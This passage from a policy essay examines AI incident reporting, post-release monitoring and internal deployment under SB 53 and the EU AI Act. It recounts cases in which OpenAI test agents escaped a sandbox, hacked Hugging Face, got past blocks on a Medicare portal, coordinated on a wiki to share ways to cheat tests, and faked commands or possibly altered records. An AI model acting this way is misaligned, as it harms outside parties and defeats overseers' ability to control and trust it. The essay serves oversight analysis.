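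These cases probably did not qualify under SB 53, but they illustrate a problem with any deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident. Searching carefully makes a company more likely to have to report, and a company that avoids looking may never have to. To show that such a company broke the reporting rule, the state would have to prove that the company had discovered the incident. The state might have an easier case under another part of the act if the company had promised in its safety framework to review the logs.

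The penalties also give smaller companies little reason to report. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil fines apply only to large ones. A startup that trained a frontier model and earned $400 million a year could miss the deadline without risking a fine under the act.

### Why the duty still helps

A reporting duty makes concealing a reportable incident a violation in itself. Without one, a developer that keeps quiet may have broken no law, and an overseer would have to find a false statement or a broken promise to act on. The act's good-faith exception for misleading statements does not cover missing reports. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company withheld a report can also lawfully tell the Attorney General.

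Suppose a large developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that an internal agent has been falsifying the records its monitor reads, and that this plainly raises catastrophic risk. The company must tell Cal OES by March 16 but does not. In April, it describes the monitoring as reliable in its confidential summary of risks from internal use. In June, an engineer gives the Attorney General an internal message from March 1 about the falsified records.

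The Attorney General would still have to show that the event met the definition. But the message would establish when the company knew, and Cal OES could confirm that no report arrived by March 16. The April summary would be further evidence of an attempt to mislead. If the company had also broken its published procedure for handling incidents, that would be another violation. The company could be fined up to $3 million for three violations.

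Reports can also expose deception, because a developer has to keep several accounts consistent. Officials can compare a report with the company's quarterly summaries, the transparency report on the same model, and the victim's records. If the company told the AI Office in Brussels that its agents had operated for six days and told California officials that they had operated for two, at least one of the reports would be wrong. Investigators would then know which logs to ask for, though the mismatch would not prove intent, since an early report may contain a mistake.

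This kind of comparison is possible only if officials share the information they hold. SB 53 allows but doesn't require Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass reports to the federal government. The act also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, even if California receives no reports under the federal rule. That would spare developers from filing twice but could leave the state with less information to compare.

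### Aviation and medical devices

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California collect reports of harm from AI. Aviation and medical regulators have long collected reports of harm in their own industries, and they do not rely on the company alone. In the European Union, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers must report certain safety events, including near misses, within 72 hours. They usually report to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority.

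The United States also has a voluntary aviation reporting system, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally won't penalize someone for an unintentional violation they report within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime, so pilots can admit mistakes more safely. SB 53 protects employees from retaliation but offers developers no similar leniency for reporting their own failures. Leniency would be harder to justify for companies, because a developer could report a serious breach just before a journalist exposed it and claim credit for candor.

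Medical device makers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days. They must report a malfunction even if it hurt nobody, as long as a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A similar rule for AI would cover the agent that nearly shut down the water plant. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report problems directly.

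Even so, regulators miss many incidents. *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting*, a 1986 report by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress made hospital reporting compulsory in 1990. *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting* (Dolbeer, 2009) estimated that a voluntary FAA system received about 39% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife from 2004 to 2008. Both figures are old, and pilots may not report a small bird that did no damage, so neither is a good estimate of how often companies hide serious incidents.

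The scandal over PIP's silicone breast implants is a closer comparison. Surgeons' reports accounted for less than a fifth of the implants' reported rupture rate, and PIP's own reports accounted for the rest. Because most competitors reported nothing, PIP's higher rate looked like a sign of diligent reporting. A regulator that sees many reports from one AI company and none from another will have the same difficulty telling which is safer.

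If outsiders report incidents as well as developers, a regulator can estimate how many incidents nobody reported. Suppose that, over several years, developers report 12 incidents and outsiders report 10, with 6 on both lists. The developers reported 6 of the 10 incidents that outsiders reported, or 60%. If they also reported 60% of all incidents, the total would be 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two lists contain 16 different incidents, so about 4 would be missing from both.

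The estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to learn of incidents that developers report than of those they hide. This is doubtful for AI, because incidents inside a company's own network are easier to hide and harder for outsiders to notice, so the true number of unreported incidents would probably be higher than the estimate. Still, the overlap between developers' and outsiders' reports would give the state some evidence about developers' honesty, which it can hardly get from developers' reports alone.

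### Reports from the public

In California, developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A company could use it after an AI agent attacked its servers. A contractor who saw an incident could also use it, but SB 53 would not protect the contractor from losing work for reporting it.

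Cal OES must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A member of the public also has to explain why the event qualifies, which can be hard without the developer's logs. For example, a hacked company might know that the intruder used an AI agent but not which model the agent ran on, whether that model was large enough to count as a frontier model, or whether it had deceived its developer.

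### What the public can learn

The public can't request incident reports, but Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Even those officials may receive redacted versions, according to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters (2025). Confidentiality may encourage companies to report frankly, and publishing a detailed account of an intrusion could help someone repeat it. But confidentiality also stops journalists and researchers from comparing a company's report with what they know.

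From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The entry for these reports in the State of California's public register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has space for a link to each one, so the public will probably be able to read them. If only two or three companies have filed, Cal OES may have to leave out most details to avoid identifying the companies. Even a count of each kind of incident would show whether any developer had reported deception by a model.

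It is unclear whether Cal OES has received any reports. When Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked at the August hearing whether the portal had received any, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but gave no number. Snow said the public knew of the recent intrusions because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily. Cal OES had since briefed developers on their duties. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

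By November, the governor's office had described dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most may have fallen below SB 53's thresholds, so a lack of reports would not by itself mean that developers had broken the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

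There appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident. California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face intrusion. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns cybersecurity incidents, and no court has decided it.

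## Monitoring AI systems after release

An incident report covers one event that a developer judged serious enough to report. Monitoring after release can also detect failures too small or scattered for anyone to report, which can show that a developer's safety claim was false or has since become false. But the most useful evidence, the record of what users asked and the model answered, usually belongs to the developer.

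### Who holds the evidence

Each request to a commercial model leaves a record on the seller's computers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate models in use, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google measure how much text a model reads and writes for each request. The companies keep these records and use them for billing. If the developer stores the conversations themselves, they are in its logs.

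Developers search this material in layers, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Fast filters check requests and answers as they pass, slower ones examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic searches of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. Other people see parts of the same activity:

| Source | What it can show | Who holds the data | Can the developer withhold it? |
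|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | How often the model fails across all conversations | The developer | Yes, unless an authority can demand them |
| Abuse reports | Failures that users notice and report | The developer, and any user who kept a copy | Yes, but users can publish their own copies |
| Business customers | Failures in products they built on the model | The customer | No, though a contract may limit what the customer says |
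| Victims | Harm, but often not its cause | The victim, and sometimes the police | No, but it may hold the logs that would prove the cause |
| Outside researchers | Failures they can provoke | The researchers | No, but it can close their accounts |
| Public incident databases | Events that reached the press or that someone submitted | The database's operators | No, but it can keep an event from becoming public |

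Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those were probably ordinary service faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often monitors miss harm.

Public databases collect reports of AI incidents noticed by people outside the company. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes events that nearly caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media and counts only events that led to harm, so the two can give different totals for the same month. Neither can show how often a model fails, because a rise in entries could come from more harm, more users or more press interest. They are more useful for finding an event that a developer left out of its own account.

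### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software, to monitor them for as long as they are in use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that providers must collect and analyze performance data, including data from the businesses that use the system, to check that it still complies with the act. They must also write a monitoring plan as part of the product's technical documentation. The Commission was going to set a binding template for this plan. Since the Digital Omnibus, it only has to issue guidance with a template by September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. That deadline is three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

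For the most capable general-purpose models, the details are in the EU's voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign to monitoring their models after release, so that they can tell whether the risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs an update. The suggested methods include:

- collecting users' feedback and offering anonymous reporting channels
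- paying outsiders who find flaws
- searching public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model
- analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy
- monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to users

The code does not specify how many conversations a company must examine. The company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples from each relevant safety test, and more if the office asks, but it only has to describe the model's actual use. Officials can therefore check the company's grading of its tests more easily than its grading of customers' conversations.

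The AI Office can demand more. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended act, when a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own model, the office can order access and explanations, inspect the company's premises and require it to keep data. An order to keep data could be important because a company may routinely delete the logs that would show what it knew. A company that defies a formal order for information can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the maximum penalty would be about $68,000 a day, and the total would pass SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million on the fifteenth day.

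The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The companies had volunteered documents earlier, but the office had found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents that prompted the questions.

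Staffing may limit how much the office can do with the answers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect in August. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

Members of the public can also complain to the office, but the European Commission tells them not to use the office's complaint form for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models have a separate form for such breaches. A user who notices that a chatbot's safeguards are weaker than its developer stated has no equivalent form. Users must also give their name when they make the complaints that the office does accept.

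### Protecting outsiders who look for flaws

In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues argued that AI was far behind software security in how outsiders report flaws and how companies respond. They proposed that researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A shared system would send each report to every company affected, since a trick that defeats one model often works on others.

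A standard form would help expose deception because it would record the exact version of the system, the date and the steps that produced the failure. In the 99% example, the company could not easily dismiss fifty such reports about the version on sale as problems with an old model, although the reports would not show the overall failure rate.

Safe harbors address a fear that earlier research had documented. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarizes a 2024 study which found that none of seven leading developers fully protected outside researchers. Some companies suspended people who reported flaws. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that Meta and Anthropic at the time kept sole discretion to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety after reading a draft of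 the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors to stop companies from suspending researchers' accounts as well as from suing them. The safe harbors would protect only people who follow disclosed rules, report flaws responsibly and do not misuse private data. Companies could offer these protections by contract without waiting for a law. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors to California in 2025, but SB 53 did not create one.

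Developers and others have since adopted parts of these proposals:

- The EU code bars companies that sign it from retaliating against the independent evaluators to whom they give access, provided that the evaluators follow certain rules. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, but it chooses the evaluators.
- HackerOne (2026), a security company that runs flaw-reporting programs, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January. An executive told CyberScoop that it builds on a Justice Department policy on good-faith security research. It protects researchers only at companies that adopt it.
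- OpenAI (2026) opened a public program in March that pays for reports of safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent.

OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards, so it would not accept most evidence against the 99% figure. It accepts hijacking attacks only if they work at least half the time. This rule saves staff from investigating reports they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that work once in 1,000 attempts, which could still affect many people if someone tried them on millions of users.

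OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programs. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, describes one that offers $25,000 for a technique that defeats the safeguards on all five questions in a biology set. Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The post also criticizes OpenAI for not publishing which reports it accepts in its public program, or why, so outsiders can't tell whether few rewards mean few flaws or a strict definition of a flaw. It makes sense to keep methods of getting help with biological weapons secret, but OpenAI could publish how many reports it received and accepted, and how many flaws it fixed, without describing any of them.

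### What a test before release cannot show

Developers often change a model after testing it. A customer can detect some changes by sending the same requests every week. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 400 borderline requests one Monday and 40 the next. Such a large drop would rarely happen by chance, so the developer has probably changed the model, its filters or its hidden instructions. The customer can't tell which, but can ask why the company has not updated its safety report.

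Safeguards can also weaken when the developer changes nothing. People share new jailbreaks after a release, so a filter that blocked 99% of dangerous requests in a test may block only 90% two months later. The company was honest when it published the 99% figure, but once its own monitoring shows 90%, staff who tell a regulator that the safeguards still block 99% are no longer making an honest error. Monitoring records can show what the company knew and when. A duty to monitor also makes it harder for a company to justify not checking whether its safeguards still work.

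A third possibility is that a model causes harm far more often than its developer reported. Rare failures may not appear in a test of 2,000 requests. But a service with a million conversations a day would produce 1,000 failures daily if 1 in 1,000 conversations failed, and 100 if 1 in 10,000 did.

### How many conversations must someone sample?

Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 health conversations, but a critic suspects the rate is 1 in 1,000. An auditor could check by having doctors grade a random sample of health conversations from the logs.

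In 1,000 conversations, the auditor should expect one failure if the critic is right and 0.1 if the developer is right. But even at the higher rate, the chance of finding none is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so a clean sample of this size would prove little. Larger samples allow a stricter rule for raising the alarm:

| Conversations sampled | Failures needed to raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a false alarm if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
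|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 6,300 | 3 | 95% | 3% |

About 3,000 conversations would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart, and 6,300 nearly always would. To confirm the developer's figure, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure, which would give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

These numbers are correct only if the doctors recognize every failure. If they missed half, the chance of detecting the higher rate with 3,000 conversations would fall from 80% to 44%. The sample also has to contain the relevant kind of conversation. If only 1 conversation in 5,000 were a dangerous request, reviewers would have to search about 15 million conversations at random to find 3,000 such requests. Developers use automated filters to find them, but the sample will leave out any new kind of attack that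 the filters miss.

A failure rate can rise because users have changed, even if the model has not. If more seriously ill people started using a chatbot, for example, it might fail more often, and the developer's original figure could still have been honest. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the incoming data and for worse performance. A review they cite found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

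Random sampling would not help if the developer deleted the failures first. To detect deletions, the auditor could compare the number of stored conversations with billing records, some of which the developer does not control. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models and keeps its own billing data. A developer that removed 10,000 conversations from its logs would have to explain why customers had paid for them. This check would not work for free services, or where the developer had promised customers not to store their conversations.

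### Privacy, attribution and delay

An auditor who reads 6,300 health conversations will learn things that people may not have told their families. Removing names only partly protects users, because attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymized data, according to research cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Removing more detail protects users better but makes it harder to trace what caused a failure. Automated graders could limit how much people read, but the auditor would then have to check the grader as well as the chatbot.

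Linking harm to a particular model is difficult even when the harm is obvious. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described ways to trace harm or content back to a model after it left the company's systems, though companies may do more than their policies describe. If a fraud victim has only the text of an email, the developer may be able to say truthfully that nothing proves its model wrote it. With open-weight models, the developer may not know either, because people run them on their own computers and the developer receives no logs.

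Monitoring also usually finds harm after it has happened. Even if the auditor graded a sample every night, the service with a million conversations a day would give dangerous advice about 1,000 times before the first result arrived. That would be too late for a failure that could kill many people at once, so monitoring can't replace tests before release.

### Internal deployment

Outsiders can gather almost no evidence about models that companies deploy only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper argue that this matters to the public even if every released model is safe, because companies use internal models to build the next ones. Internal models may also have more access to company systems than released ones.

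They identify three gaps in the rules. One is that it's unclear which internal uses the rules cover. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company could call months of daily use an experiment. Kwon and Casper think the EU act probably covers most internal use because its exemption for scientific research is narrow, but nobody has tested this in court.

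The second gap is that internal models change between assessments. A company could assess a model in January, then train it a little further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the model might be able to do much more, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have to disclose the changes individually. California would receive only the company's next quarterly summary.

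The third gap is that an authority may not know what to ask for. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that officials could not use that power if they did not know a company had a powerful internal model. New York's register will identify the large developers but not the models each one runs internally. For models that never go on sale, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to receive mostly a general description of the company's safety procedures.

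A developer could therefore tell an overseer that staff rarely use a model, or that it has never tried to evade its monitors, and outsiders could not check either claim by using the model. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring companies to keep auditable logs of changes, tests and incidents, and letting regulators inspect them periodically. Regulators would need staff who could understand the logs, and companies would have to trust regulators with valuable secrets. A legal trigger based on the total computing power a model uses in operation would be harder to evade than one based on the word "extensively", though it might catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

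Records held by other companies could be used to partly check a developer's claims. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies cloud services and hardware as places where overseers can see who is using computing power and for what. If a developer rented its computers, the cloud company's bills could contradict a claim that the developer had barely used a model. But the bills would not show what the model did, and a developer with its own data centers would hold the usage records itself.

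## How OpenAI's 2026 agent incidents came to light

Outsiders seldom learn what an AI company's internal models do unless the models' activity leaves the company's network. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. By the end of September, more incidents involving OpenAI's agents had become public. Together, the incidents are the best real test so far of how evidence about a developer reaches outsiders, though they mostly concern the agents' actions rather than OpenAI's published safety figures.

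### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the known dates come from OpenAI, the company under scrutiny.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
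| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
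| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible |

OpenAI's tools gave two warnings before the attack, but staff did not understand how serious they were. In early July, the managers in charge of incident response did not realize that agents had been using the server to communicate, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Information had failed to reach the right people inside the FAA in much the same way before the 737 MAX crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI staff hadn't noticed the agents' behavior for weeks. The later technical report suggests that some did notice,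 but that the information did not reach the right people. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

None of the three alerts was triggered by the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, which had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but the tests ran without them.

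OpenAI announced its role on July 21, only one day after the evidence matched but 24 days after the first alert. The California agency that collects incident reports decided that the intrusion fell below SB 53's threshold. Had the act's 15-day deadline applied, it would have expired on July 12 if counted from the first alert on June 27, while the agents were attacking Hugging Face, or on August 4 if counted from the match on July 20.

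More details emerged in stages. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) covered the first announcement, which concerned Hugging Face. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that by July 30, OpenAI had disclosed four more services that its agents had accessed. A company that waits for a complete account leaves victims uninformed, so gradual disclosure is not suspicious in itself. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail or to let outside researchers in.

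### METR's invited review

METR had been asking for reviews of this kind. In late July, The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and have the worst cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. On July 29, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI, which brought in two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher.

The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period under review, from June 26 to July 13. This left out the agents' earlier behavior in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered:

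- which models took part, and what instructions they had
- what the agents did, in what order and for what reasons
- whether they hid their actions or worked together
- whether the design of the hacking test had contributed, a question that OpenAI asked METR to add

None of the review's questions was about people at OpenAI. The reviewers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to fix the problem. They could not examine why staff let a test continue on June 27, or who knew what by July 5. The review could therefore show that OpenAI had described its agents incorrectly, but was poorly suited to showing that anyone there had done so on purpose.

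The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. The company had first offered two days and about 285 transcripts, records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR complained that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a fuller set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. The reviewers also received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and interviewed nine researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

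Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. One of 2 million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading ten hours a day could not have finished two such transcripts in that time. The reviewers relied on AI agents running on an OpenAI model to search the rest. They found that these agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

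To check for missing transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts behind a tenth of the messages, about 10 of the 100 would have had no match. METR concluded that it had transcripts for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, the check would miss anything left out of both the messages and the transcripts, and OpenAI supplied both. METR and an OpenAI researcher also examined other entries from the same storage area and found no sign of hidden messages.

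Other points rested on OpenAI's word or on records that agents might have altered. METR could not confirm:

- that June 26 was the first time agents had gained full control of the internal server
- that OpenAI had not edited the transcripts, though it saw no sign of this
- that agents had not changed the message records, which OpenAI copied only after agents had gained the power to do so
- the claims in OpenAI's own report, which it did not see before publication

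At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, all in small and obvious experiments. This makes developers harder to investigate. If an important record is missing or false, the company may not have tampered with it, and even honest staff may be unable to explain it.

METR could describe the general terms of the review without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting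 and redaction decisions.

In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that METR's access was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. Both criticisms are fair, but the review still produced evidence that OpenAI had little reason to want published. METR reported that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 joined the attack. It added in a footnote that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards of several kinds since at least May. METR had agreed not to investigate whether there was a broader pattern, but the public learned of another case nine days after its report.

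### A German wiki

On September 4, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed that AI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site about programming that anyone can edit. The agents had made more than 15,000 edits since May, many of them to exchange ways to cheat on tests. A small group of outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale and the independent researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity while searching the internet in late August for signs of unauthorized AI agents.

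The researchers then had to work out whose agents these were. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen those names. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The visits to the wiki by people at OpenAI were better evidence. Nolan reports that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after such visits, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its article.

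Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion. Four people said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It said the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that intrusion. The company also said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. It later argued that the wiki resembled cases it had already made public and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior.

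OpenAI is right that no American law clearly required it to tell the public. Its argument about relevance is weaker, because readers of the August 26 reports would have wanted to know that agents had also organized themselves on a public website, even if that happened in a different experiment. Nolan adds that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion asking whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. Unlike a false answer, a refusal gives overseers reason to suspect that something is missing, but it still left Congress uninformed.

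The European Commission may have learned more. On September 7 it confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it would not say when. If OpenAI filed the report before Reuters published, the EU's reporting duty gave a regulator information while Congress and the public knew nothing; otherwise, the duty added little to what was already in the news.

### Australian and American government sites

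On June 18, an OpenAI research team used an internal model to look up public spending on medicines in Australia. The country's Medicare statistics portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent found another way in, according to *OpenAI-Agent knackt Australiens Medicare-Portal* (Cornelißen, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public 97 days later, on September 23, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

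OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion roughly three months after it happened. The delay could include both the time OpenAI's staff took to notice the intrusion and the time they then took to report it. If they discovered it in mid-September while searching old logs, OpenAI was slow to notice but quick to report. It would be far worse if they discovered it in June and waited months to report it. To find out which happened, an authority could ask for the date of the first internal message about the incident.

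Two days after Albanese spoke, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used American government websites in unexpected ways. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the agents visited two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and collected data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI said the agents took only public information and did not enter any accounts. The company found the activity during a continuing review of its models' misbehavior.

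Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, searched data on the open web and found a more serious incident, in which agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce also found suspicious activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, but it could not clearly attribute all of this to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

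The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the American incidents happened without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the company had been slower to reveal such incidents than it wanted to be.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found or reported it | When the public learned of OpenAI's role |
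|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face found the attack, and the two companies matched their evidence | July 21, after 10 days |
| German wiki | From May | Outside researchers; OpenAI knew weeks earlier, according to Reuters' sources | September 4, after more than 3 months |
| Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI told the Australian government | September 23, after 97 days |
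| SEC and Census Bureau sites | Before late September | OpenAI's review | September 25 |
| Education Department site (attempted hack) | Before late September | Transluce, which attributes it tentatively to OpenAI | September 25 |

### The October dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three said the company had punished them for their safety work. Both accounts could describe the same conduct, since an employee might share a confidential document because of a safety concern. To judge between them, a court would want to know what information was involved, who received it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same rules.

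Whoever is right in the dispute, it matters whether SB 53 would protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator about worries over a model. Outside evaluators now work inside several AI companies, and a worried employee may find it natural to talk to one of them.

SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law probably would not protect an employee who reported to an evaluator from METR or Apollo Research, even one with a desk in the developer's office, because evaluators are not among the recipients those laws cover. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence employees covers reports to the authorities, so it would not cancel a rule against sharing files with evaluators.

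Suppose a safety engineer tells an embedded evaluator on Monday that the company's published 99% safeguard figure came from an older model. On Tuesday she reports the same thing to the Attorney General, and on Friday the company dismisses her for Monday's conversation. The act protects her report to the Attorney General, and the timing would help her argue that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the conversation alone. It might succeed if it had dismissed other people for similar leaks. If she had spoken only to the evaluator, she would have had no claim under the act.

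An employee who knows this will report to the Attorney General first or not report at all. That is a loss, because an evaluator can often judge a technical concern better than a government lawyer. The footnote in METR's review shows what employees can reveal when they talk to evaluators, but those researchers spoke in interviews that OpenAI had allowed.

California could add evaluators to the list of people employees may report to. Developers would object that evaluators also work for their competitors and that every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The law could limit this risk by covering only evaluators the developer has already admitted under a confidentiality agreement, and only information relevant to safety. Evaluators would also need the right to pass serious concerns to the authorities, which some confidentiality agreements forbid. Even without such a law, developers could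 promise in writing not to punish staff for talking honestly with an invited evaluator.

### California's lawsuit

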